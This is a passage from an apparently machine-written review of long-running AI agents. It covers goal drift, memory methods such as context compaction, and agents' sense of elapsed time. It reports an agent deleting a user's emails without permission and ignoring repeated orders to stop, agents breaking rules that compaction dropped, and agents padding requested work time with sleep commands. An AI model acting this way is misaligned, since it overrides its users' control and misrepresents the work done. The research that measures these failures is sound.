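*Emergence World* (2026) introduces a simulated world where groups of agents run continuously for weeks. It argues that ability over long periods must be measured separately because short tasks test something different. To show whether agents keep their goals, such a measurement would have to distinguish an agent that has lost its goal from one that finds the work too hard.

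One way would be to give many copies of an agent the same goal for a month, in a simulation where the fourth week's work is no harder than the first's. A fixed rule would score their actions throughout, as in the trading simulation. At set times $t$, the experimenters would duplicate the whole simulated world. The original agent would continue in one copy with its transcript and notes, and in the other a fresh agent, running the same model in the same harness, would take over with only the original instruction and a list of useful facts, such as suppliers' prices. The effect of the accumulated history is then

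$D(t) = \text{score}_{\text{fresh}}(t) - \text{score}_{\text{original}}(t)$

If $D$ grows from week to week, the agent's own history is causing it to drift from its goal. If both scores fall together, the situation has become harder, perhaps because of the original agent's earlier mistakes, rather than the agent having lost its goal. Some copies should also deal with people who want them to do something else, since agents that keep to their goal in a simulation without that pressure might still give away the stock in a real shop.

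The number of copies tested matters as much as the length of the run. If 30 copies of an agent all keep their goal for a month, the true share that would abandon it could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 copies with no failures.

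## What agents remember from one session to the next

To keep a goal for a month, an agent needs a way to carry information from one run to the next. The harness can put the whole history into a longer context window, summarize it, or save it in a searchable store and fetch parts later. Developers can also train the model on what happened, which changes its weights.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Main cost | Typical failure |
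|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | Every word, until the window is full | Nothing before then | The model processes the whole history at every call | The model relies on the wrong one of several conflicting statements |
| Compaction | A summary | Details and, often, rules | An extra call for each summary | The agent continues its task without a prohibition |
| Searchable store | Whatever the agent or harness saves | For that run, anything the search misses | Time spent searching | The agent acts on an old or false note |
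| Changed weights | Facts and skills, mixed in with everything else the model knows | Often the source of a lesson, sometimes older skills | Training and new safety tests | The model can recite a fact but does not use it |

### Longer context windows

The forum agent could in principle keep its whole week in context, since its 416,000 tokens would fit in the million-token windows that several models now have. But each check would then include the text of all earlier ones, so over the week the model would process $2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 208)$, or about 43 million tokens. That is roughly a hundred times as many as if each check included only its own 2,000 tokens, although caching lowers the cost.

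Accuracy also tends to fall as the context grows, which researchers call *context rot*. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, with contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model did worse with the longer context, and most made up more answers. GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

Context length may matter less than conflicting information within the context. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) surrounded a fact with neutral filler, and four of five models still retrieved it 97% to 100% of the time. Adding a single statement that gave a rival value for the same item multiplied the measured loss by 9 to 110. Most of these contexts were short, but *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also found little effect from padding in much longer ones. It added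 irrelevant problems to a set of puzzles, and GPT-5.5 solved 44.2% of the puzzles with about 99,000 tokens of context and 42.0% with about 790,000, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An agent's history is full of competing statements. A week on the forum might contain the original deadline, a proposal to move it and someone else's deadline for a different job. The history also contains failed attempts, which may make the agent more likely to give up. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models gave up on long searches, or gave hesitant wrong answers, long before their context windows were full.

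### What summaries leave out

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses compact the context when it reaches 90% to 95% of the window. The full transcript may still exist on disk, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that it no longer fits in the window, so consulting all of it would mean compacting it again for every query.

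In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction disrupts a task. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway through, and had one of twelve models shorten the transcript to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the original run had needed to finish from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. These limits were strict, and an agent with the full transcript might sometimes have run out of actions too, so ordinary compaction probably does less damage.

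When a summary omitted something, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. The agent was more likely to stop too early when a summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

The damage from compaction depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored. In web searches, where the evidence existed only in the transcript, the agent succeeded 52.9% of the time when compaction came a quarter of the way through, but only 34.6% when it came at the three-quarters point. In programming, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points, because by the later one most of the work was in the code. Starting from the code at the three-quarters point, with neither transcript nor summary, the agent still completed 71.9% of the programming tasks.

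Compaction can look harmless in task scores even when the summaries leave out rules the agent was given. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long research and programming tasks whether the harness compacted the context rarely or often. But one benchmark also told agents not to copy the program they were recreating, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. Although the prompt for the summaries asked for constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

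Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They attribute this to the model concentrating on what it needs to continue the work, which it can do without remembering a prohibition.

The cheating in these experiments began before the first compaction, so the missing rules do not explain it. Attempts to recreate an accident with somebody's email provide better evidence that lost rules change behaviour.

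### An agent that would not wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. Ahmed (2026) recounts the case in the Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost the instruction in the process.

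The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The screenshots Willison describes show three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while the agent kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

Yue herself attributed the failure to compaction, but she was not sure that this fully explained it. She had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop. Still, Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that the instruction to wait was vulnerable because it was only in the chat, whereas a file called MEMORY.md survives compaction. The agent saved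 the rule to its memory afterwards.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary had kept the instruction.

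*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows the pattern across seven models. None of them broke a rule that was still in full view, but after one compaction they broke rules 30% of the time. In the cases that a judging model checked, they broke 38% of the rules missing from the summary and none of those still in it. Violations of rules specific to one organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models tend to follow anyway.

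Whether an agent follows its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the rules when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

### Fifty compactions, with and without pinning

The model writes every summary from the previous one, so a small risk at each step adds up, as with the forum agent's rewritten notes. Suppose that each summary keeps a given instruction with probability 0.98, and that nothing restores a lost instruction.

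The chance that the instruction survives is then about 82% after 10 compactions and about 36% ($0.98^{50}$) after 50. An agent that started with ten such instructions would have three or four left on average after 50 compactions. If the losses were independent, the chance of keeping all ten would be about 1 in 24,000.

The rules in Salle and colleagues' experiment disappeared faster than this. About 36% were left after ten compactions, an average survival rate of roughly 0.90 per compaction. A constant rate fits poorly, though, because the first summary kept 69% of the rules, and at that rate less than 3% would be left after ten. The average also combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

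*Pinning* an instruction means storing it word for word outside the summary and adding it to every new context. The number of compactions then doesn't affect whether the instruction is kept. If the harness has a 0.98 chance of recognising and pinning the instruction at the start, the instruction also has a 0.98 chance of still being there after 50 compactions, as long as the storage doesn't fail.

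Wang and colleagues tested a version of this in which a small model reads each user message and keeps a list of constraints. The list preserved more than 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for summaries alone. Agents that received the list followed the constraints 93% to 96% of the time. In Chen's experiments, pinning about 47 tokens brought violations back to zero.

An agent may still not follow a pinned instruction. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues tried restating the order to wait once compaction had taken place, and the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the original sessions, the summary had recast the job as deleting promotional email and spam, and a description like that works against a restated rule. The harness must also unpin an instruction once the user withdraws it, or the agent will keep asking for permission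 that it already has.

### Searching a store of past work

An agent can keep its past in a searchable store instead of fitting it into one summary. In a common design, software cuts the saved text into passages and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers. It represents the agent's current question the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The store can hold far more than any context window, but the agent sees only what the search returns.

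Early tests of such systems used questions about old conversations. The conversations in LoCoMo (2024) span up to 35 sessions but contain only 9,000 to 16,000 tokens each, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). LongMemEval has 500 questions about longer histories, typically about 115,000 tokens. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that some of these questions concern facts that have changed, and that others have no answer in the history.

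*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents with nearly perfect scores on LoCoMo do badly when they have to act on what they remember. Each of its 701 tasks consists of several sessions that depend on each other. For example, an agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a lens that fits it in a later one. Average success ranged from 9% to 20% across the systems tested. None completed any of the group-trip tasks, in which each new traveller's wishes refer to other people's plans.

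In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the individual purchases correctly with its full history in context, but it completed only 12% of the six-item orders. If each purchase had independently had a 79% chance of success, it would have completed about 24%. The lower figure fits He and colleagues' finding that agents do worse the further they get into a task. Some of the tasks, such as those in research-level mathematics, were also hard for other reasons. Most of the models date from 2025, so current agents would probably score higher.

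Elaborate memory systems did not help much. Agents using the same small OpenAI model had an average success rate of 16% with the full history, 20% when they searched the raw text by meaning, and 12% to 14% with systems that rewrote the history into their own notes. Memory stores were most useful in long web searches, where the history was too long for the model to use well, but they were slower, taking 90 to 133 seconds per session compared with 34 to 82 seconds for agents with the full history.

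*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether a memory store can give an agent the knowledge of an experienced colleague. The researchers recorded agents working on customised websites and wrote 451 questions about page layouts, procedures and recurring traps. The largest histories contain 115 million tokens, more than a hundred times what fits in a million-token context window. The strongest ordinary search system answered 48.5% of the questions correctly. A system that saved the recordings as files and had a coding agent search them answered 72.5% correctly, but took about two minutes per question instead of less than a second.

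Finding the right recording is only part of the difficulty. Wu and colleagues gave a coding agent only the recordings that contained the answers. It got about 90% of the answerable questions right overall, but only about half of those on recurring traps.

### How a false note lasts

An agent's memory store can preserve mistakes as well as facts. Suppose somebody writes on the forum on Tuesday that the converter probably can't handle images, and the agent saves this as "The converter can't handle images." On Wednesday it repeats the claim to a reader. On Thursday a new run checks the note against the thread and finds a comment that agrees with it, so the claim now seems to have two sources, although the agent wrote both. Something similar may have happened in the AI Village to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose notes were full of supposed software errors.

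Repeated rewriting gives such errors more chances to appear. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* rules out context length as the cause of a collapse in its agents' performance and attributes it to the way they turned experiences into general lessons. A safer note would be "Comment 22 says the converter probably can't handle images; not tested." It keeps the source and the doubt, so the agent can see what to check in a later run.

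A simple calculation shows how useful checking could be. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the forum agent's 208 runs has a 0.5% chance of saving a false note that matters. If no run ever corrects such a note, the chance that the agent has one by Friday is $1 - 0.995^{208}$, or 65%. Halving the error rate would reduce this to 41%. But if each run also had a 5% chance of finding and correcting an existing false note, the chance would be about 9%, even at the original error rate.

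### Training the model on its experience

A model can retain a lesson in its weights without needing a summary or a search. Updating weights during use without losing older skills is called *continual learning*, which is close to the ability that Patel thought AI workers lacked.

The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. The same weights serve many skills, so adjusting them for a new skill can damage others. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that this gets worse as language models get larger, and tries to limit it by retraining the model on earlier experiences from its use.

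Even a fact that a model retains may be of little use. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on one fact after another and found that they could recite a newly learned fact more easily than they could use it. Training on varied examples helped more than repeating the same one.

Several methods from 2026 reduce these problems. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) freezes the model's original weights and learns small adjustments to its internal activity, which reduced forgetting compared with strong alternatives. *RPMem* (2026) carries a learned memory between sessions as parameters instead of text. On one test of memory across sessions, it beat the better of two alternatives, giving the model no history or the full history, by 6 to 20 percentage points on each of five models.

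No method works best for everything. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning adapted best to changes in facts but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. Compressing the context made models more efficient but did little to help them learn new tasks. Continual learning has made progress in research but is not yet a general replacement for notes.

Safety may be a bigger obstacle to updating a model in use than the computing it requires. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback is "loss of certification", because the model's test results and safety reviews all refer to the old weights. If an agent learned every night, each day's evaluation would be out of date by the next day. A false lesson in the weights would also be much harder to find and delete than a false line in a file.

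### A decisive test of memory

Recent benchmarks already include most of what such a test would need. *When Does Memory Help?* scores the final state of a changing simulated world, so an agent must act on the latest information. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether agents avoid using memories that are no longer valid. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measures results on professional tasks and lets each harness use its own method to select what to keep.

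A decisive test could combine these in a simulated office where an agent works for several weeks. In the first week, the agent would learn a supplier's price, two prohibitions and a promise to a customer, all from conversations and recorded nowhere else. Later, the price would change, the user would lift one of the prohibitions, and a colleague would tell the agent something false. Each of the four methods would start with the same model and the same budget of money and time.

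Every simulated office should also have a second version that differs in one early detail, such as whether the user allowed the agent to delete files. If the agent deletes the same files in both versions three weeks later, the detail did not affect its actions, even if the agent can repeat that detail when asked.

Some copies of the agent should start each session with no memory at all, and others should get a reminder of every relevant detail just before they act. If $S$ is the score in each condition, the share of the possible benefit that a memory method delivers is

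$R = \dfrac{S_{\text{memory}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{reminded}} - S_{\text{none}}}$

Wang and colleagues use a similar measure for compaction. A low $R$ means the method failed to deliver information the agent could have used. If even the reminded agents score badly, they lack the skill for the task or disregard what they know, and better memory won't help. Experimenters should calculate $R$ separately for tasks and prohibitions, since an agent may forget one sooner than the other. They should also count the sessions until the agent stops acting on the colleague's false claim.

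## Whether agents know how much time has passed

An agent can remember a promise word for word and still break it by acting a day late. An agent needs four kinds of knowledge about time to keep to a schedule, and it can have some without the others.

| What the agent has to know | In the forum example | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The date and time | Whether it is Friday, 17:00 yet | A timestamp in the context, or a command that reads the computer's clock |
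| The time since the last message | Whether comment 31 has waited ten minutes or two days for a reply | Timestamps on the messages |
| The length of its own work | How long the summary took to write | Clock readings at the start and end, or durations that tools report |
| The time left | Whether it can still finish by 17:00 | The deadline, the current time and a forecast of the remaining work |

The time left is the hardest to judge, because even with a perfect clock the agent has to predict how long it will need.

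### Tokens and seconds

A model receives tokens in order, so it can tell which came first, but their order doesn't show how far apart they were in time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write the relationship as

$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$

where $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the number of seconds per token and $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the time on a clock. While a model writes, $V$ is fairly steady, so a model that knew its own speed could estimate the time from the length of its output. For a user's messages, $V$ could be almost anything, since a person may spend an hour on one sentence or paste in ten pages at once. A pause between messages adds no tokens at all.

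The model can't observe its own speed either. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives an example in which the same 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on consumer hardware. Speed also depends on how busy the server is. In *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B ran on a single chip. With 8 simultaneous requests, it could write an answer of about 1,500 tokens in 45 seconds, but with 56 it could write only about 600.

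Agents also spend much of their time waiting for tools. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured several agents and found that tools took 54% to 73% of their time for every model. If tools took seven minutes of a ten-minute run, an agent that knew its exact speed and counted every token would still conclude that only three minutes had passed.

An agent therefore needs other cues, and most transcripts contain many. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found some in every transcript they examined. For instance, test output may show that the tests took 2.34 seconds, or a file listing may show when each file last changed. Most agents can also run a command that returns the time. In a preliminary study, the number of events in the transcript also correlated with the true running time, at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex.

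### Judging time from the length of a text

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether models connect the length of a text with the time taken to write it. They took 300 prompts, each with two answers of very different lengths, and asked six models which answer had taken longer to write. They told the models that a single model had written both answers at a constant speed. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% when they also saw the token counts.

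The researchers then added timestamps that showed the longer answer taking less time, so a model had to rely on the timestamps rather than the length. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, was right 99% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B was right 74% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 27%. When the token counts were also shown, Llama's score fell to 40%.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues supports only the claim that models know long texts take longer to write. This is weaker than their conclusion that models have some awareness of passing time, because anyone could work it out by comparing two transcripts, and no model had to time anything.

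In another test, users said they were in a hurry. The models' answers became 5% to 11% shorter on average, depending on the question set, and remained about as accurate. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may only have learned to associate "quick" with "brief". The researchers also built a game in which a model had to find a bomb on a grid before a countdown ended, and longer reasoning used up more of the time. QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B wrote less as the time ran out, while Qwen2.5-72B, whose reasoning was already short, hardly changed. The game displayed the remaining seconds at every step, so it tested how models react to a countdown rather than whether they can track time themselves.

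All six were open models, and newer generations have superseded them. The study included no commercial models.

### Acting on old information

An agent that has looked up a share price can repeat its answer if the user asks again ten seconds later, but it should check again if a day has passed. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a dataset called TicToc from 1,864 conversations of this kind. They made three versions of each conversation, with a different time gap before the last message. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

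Their score is the average of two success rates:

$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\dfrac{\text{tool used}}{\text{cases where people preferred a tool}} + \dfrac{\text{answered directly}}{\text{cases where people preferred an answer}}\right)$

An agent that always uses a tool scores 50%, as does one that never uses a tool. Without timestamps, the three versions of each conversation looked identical, so it is unsurprising that the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

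When given timestamps, most models used tools more often in both kinds of case. They also did so in longer conversations, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a measure of elapsed time. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning mentioned an actual timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

The models therefore had the information and mostly failed to use it. A general reminder that time passes had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most of the other models. Training worked much better. When Cheng and colleagues trained several small open models on some of the scenarios, the models' scores rose sharply on the rest. *TIME* (2026) likewise treats a gap between messages as a sign that the situation may have changed.

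OpenAI has superseded all of its models in the study, including GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, so the 65% ceiling may be out of date. The finding about training will probably last longer, because it suggests that the models failed largely out of habit.

### Estimates of a model's own speed

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed them. Most tasks, such as writing a haiku or fixing a bug, took between 1 and 90 seconds. On average, GPT-5's estimates were 7.0 times too high and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times too high.

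The often-quoted range of four to seven times applies only to these two models. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated the time, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the real duration, and their estimates had no significant correlation with it. GPT-5's estimates did tend to be higher for tasks that took longer, with a correlation of 0.55. Its average overestimate fell from 10 times at the lowest reasoning setting to about 5 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the work taking longer, which brought the real durations closer to the estimates, rather than to better self-knowledge.

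The models also had to say which of two tasks would take longer, and did about as well as chance on 26 difficult pairs. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of the 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task was quicker. The times differed by less than a second in four of those pairs, which weakens this evidence. The models were almost always right on pairs chosen at random.

The models' estimates after finishing a task were no more reliable. GPT-4o guessed 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds, and about 30 seconds for some longer tasks that took ten minutes. The prompts included the task and the response but no timing information. Garikaparthi thinks the problem is architectural and doubts that external timestamps can solve it. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and later agents do far better when they can see a clock.

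### Working for as long as the user asks

AgentTime, published in October 2026, tests current agents in the harnesses that people normally use. It has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to programming and AI research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added a sentence to each task asking the agent to work for a full period, from one minute to 60 hours. The period was longer than 8.3 hours in only four tasks.

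Each agent attempted every task three times, usually with each requested time four times as long as the last, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The agent could check a clock and decided when to stop, although a hidden cutoff ended any run that lasted twice as long as the task's longest requested time. A timer that the agent could not see or change recorded how long each run lasted. A run counted as on time if its length was within 5% of the requested time.

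| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |

The deviation is the typical factor by which a run misses its request. If run $i$ lasts $r_i$ and the request was $d_i$, then over $n$ runs

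$D = \exp\left(\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\ln\dfrac{r_i}{d_i}\right|\right)$

Suppose a user asks an agent three times to work for ten minutes, and it runs for 5, 10 and 40 minutes. It is off by factors of 2, 1 and 4, so $D = (2 \times 1 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2$. Without the absolute value, early and late runs would cancel out, and runs of 5 and 20 minutes would together give a perfect score of $D = 1$.

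The slope $\beta$ shows how much an agent changes its running time when the request for the same task changes:

$\dfrac{r_2}{r_1} = \left(\dfrac{d_2}{d_1}\right)^{\beta}$

With $\beta = 1$, doubling the requested time doubles the running time, and with $\beta = 0$ the requested time has no effect. If the requested time becomes 16 times longer, Fable's running time grows by a factor of $16^{0.24} \approx 1.9$, Sol's by $16^{0.58} \approx 5.0$ and Astra's by $16^{0.90} \approx 12.1$. So if each agent worked for exactly five minutes when asked for five, then when asked for 80 minutes Fable would work for about 10, Sol for about 25 and Astra for about 61.

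Fable ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped too early on 89% of the longest. It mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. Its slope was 0.77 on open-ended tasks, where the agent could always improve its result, compared with 0.16 on other tasks. A low slope is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't tell how much time has passed, because it may know that an hour remains and still decide the work is finished.

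### The same models in each other's harnesses

Fable and Astra normally use different harnesses, so the harness might explain the gap between them. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other's harness on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. The slopes were as follows:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

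Changing the model shifts the slope by about 0.7, and changing the harness shifts it by about 0.15. Only about 0.02 depends on which model is paired with which harness, so Astra's advantage does not come from working in the harness its developers built for it. This is one of the few cases where researchers have tested all four combinations of model and harness, though it measures how agents follow a requested duration rather than whether they resume an interrupted task.

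The harness affected punctuality more. Astra was on time in 61% of these runs in Codex but only 27% in Claude Code. Some of that drop may be due to the outside service used for the swapped runs. Each of Astra's steps took about 25 seconds on that service, which left little room for error in a request for 75 seconds.

An agent can miss a deadline even when it has access to a clock. Fable, running in Codex, was asked to answer a chemistry question in 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the time, started counting from that reading, and answered after 15 minutes.

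### Filling the time

Agents that stop on time may not have worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 of Astra's runs from their transcripts. In 14, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work. Astra was still improving its result, or waiting for a job it needed, in only 11 of the 49 on-time runs on tasks with tools. Fable also padded its time. It had the answer to one exam question after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

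Someone who asks for eight hours of work would want to know that the agent had finished after two, though sleeping may be a reasonable response to an instruction to spend 20 minutes on a question that takes one. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same on its longest request as on its shortest. It scored better on the longest for only about a quarter.

### Forecasts and estimates afterwards

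Astra can stop at a requested time much more accurately than it can predict how long a task will take. In a separate experiment, each agent predicted its running time on all 222 tasks, then did them in a new session with no requested duration.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 |
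| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 |

These agents overestimate how long their own tasks will take, whereas people tend to underestimate. Their forecasts still grow roughly in proportion to the real running times, with slopes between 0.89 and 1.12. In a preliminary study, the older models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted about an hour and a half for almost every programming task, with slopes of only 0.24 and 0.19. That study used different tasks, so newer models may not account for all of the improvement.

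The agents also estimated how long their finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. When Sol could see the whole session, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. With timestamps and other time cues removed, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's by about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, which is sensible given how little information it had.

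Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions, which leave few traces of time in a transcript. On the other tasks, the deviations without cues were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Models can apparently make a fair guess from a transcript full of commands and results, even without timestamps. The researchers removed the models' encrypted reasoning along with the time cues, which may explain part of the overall loss of accuracy.

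AgentTime covers only three agents from two companies, with one run for each combination of task and request and a single wording of the instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer versions of their models.

### Deadlines that do not wait

An agent that knows the time may still fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within four, five or six minutes. The system deducted time for each message as if it were spoken at 150 words a minute. Some pairs learned only the total time at the start, and others also saw the remaining seconds with every message.

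Two agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations without the countdown and 32% with it. Their offers were about equally good either way. When the limit was a number of messages instead, they reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so negotiating itself was not the difficulty.

The agents without a countdown could have estimated the time, because their instructions included the speaking speed. Their messages averaged 93 words, or 37 seconds, so four minutes allowed about six messages. When the researchers told GPT-5.1-chat-latest to track the time on its own, its success rate rose from 2% to 36%, which was higher than with the countdown. The same instruction helped GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with the instruction than with no help.

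GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when repeatedly told only that the deadline was near and that it should act with urgency than when told the exact seconds remaining. Sehgal and colleagues infer that the model had trouble changing its tactics in response to a number. The results don't generalise easily, since the countdown made a statistically significant difference for only five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made almost no deals under any condition, so we can learn little about time from its results. The study also had no human participants for comparison, and all its models are at least a generation old.

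Reasoning also takes time. Barazandeh and colleagues simulated a laboratory in which Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject samples, and the system automatically rejected a sample if the answer came late. Without a deadline, letting the model reason first cut the expected loss from bad decisions by 79%. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the answers that arrived too late were worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time, because the model reasoned longest where reasoning helped most.

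A test that measures quality and punctuality separately would overestimate the gain when the better answers arrive late. Suppose half the answers arrive on time and gain 0.05 points each over an automatic rejection, while the late half would have gained 0.35 each had they been on time. The average of the two is 0.2, and multiplying it by the share of answers that arrive on time predicts a gain of 0.1 per decision. The real gain is $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, because late answers add nothing.

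A busy server makes the problem worse. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% with 8 simultaneous requests to 1.4% with 56. The model could not have predicted this slowdown from its own text. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which simulates a working day in an office, avoids the complication by counting each turn as 30 simulated seconds for every model. This makes it a fairer test of how an agent plans its day, but a less reliable guide to whether a real agent would finish on time.

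### Feeding elapsed time into a model

A harness can also supply the time without writing it in the prompt. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, fed the number of elapsed seconds, $\tau$, directly into the internal activity of Qwen2.5-3B. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at some layer of the model, their method replaces it with

$h' = h + \alpha \odot (\gamma(\tau) \odot h + \beta(\tau))$

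where $\odot$ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Training sets $\alpha$ and the functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which determine how the elapsed time changes each number. The model then chose among four actions. For example, if a stored result stays valid for an hour, the model should reuse it after 50 minutes and refresh it after 70.

With the correct time, the model chose the right action in 93% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 55% with the time set to zero and to 33% with the time from another example. In that last case, it usually chose the action that would have been right for the false time, so it was using the number.

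A model trained to use an ordinary timestamp in the prompt did even better, scoring 99%. Without training, it scored 37% whether or not the prompt included the time, so, as with TicToc, access to the time was of little use without training. The learning was also narrow. Accuracy fell to 51% on questions about when a usage limit resets, because these questions had appeared in training only in combination with other rules. Siavoshian and colleagues don't claim that the model tracks time by itself, and they recommend ordinary code for simple checks like these.

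### Does reading a clock count?

One objection is that these agents don't know how much time has passed, because they only look it up. Garikaparthi similarly argues that models know facts about durations but have no experience of their own running time. A person without a watch can usually tell whether a meeting has lasted five minutes or an hour. People don't have to decide to use this sense, and it often reminds them to check the time. Fable apparently had no such reminder during its ten minutes of thought about a 75-second request. An agent that depends entirely on a clock will also be wrong whenever the clock is, as the ChronoState model was.

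But people also depend on clocks when they need to be precise. Someone who wakes from a deep sleep doesn't know the time until she looks at one. If an agent's notes can count as part of its memory, a clock it reliably consults can count as part of its knowledge of time.

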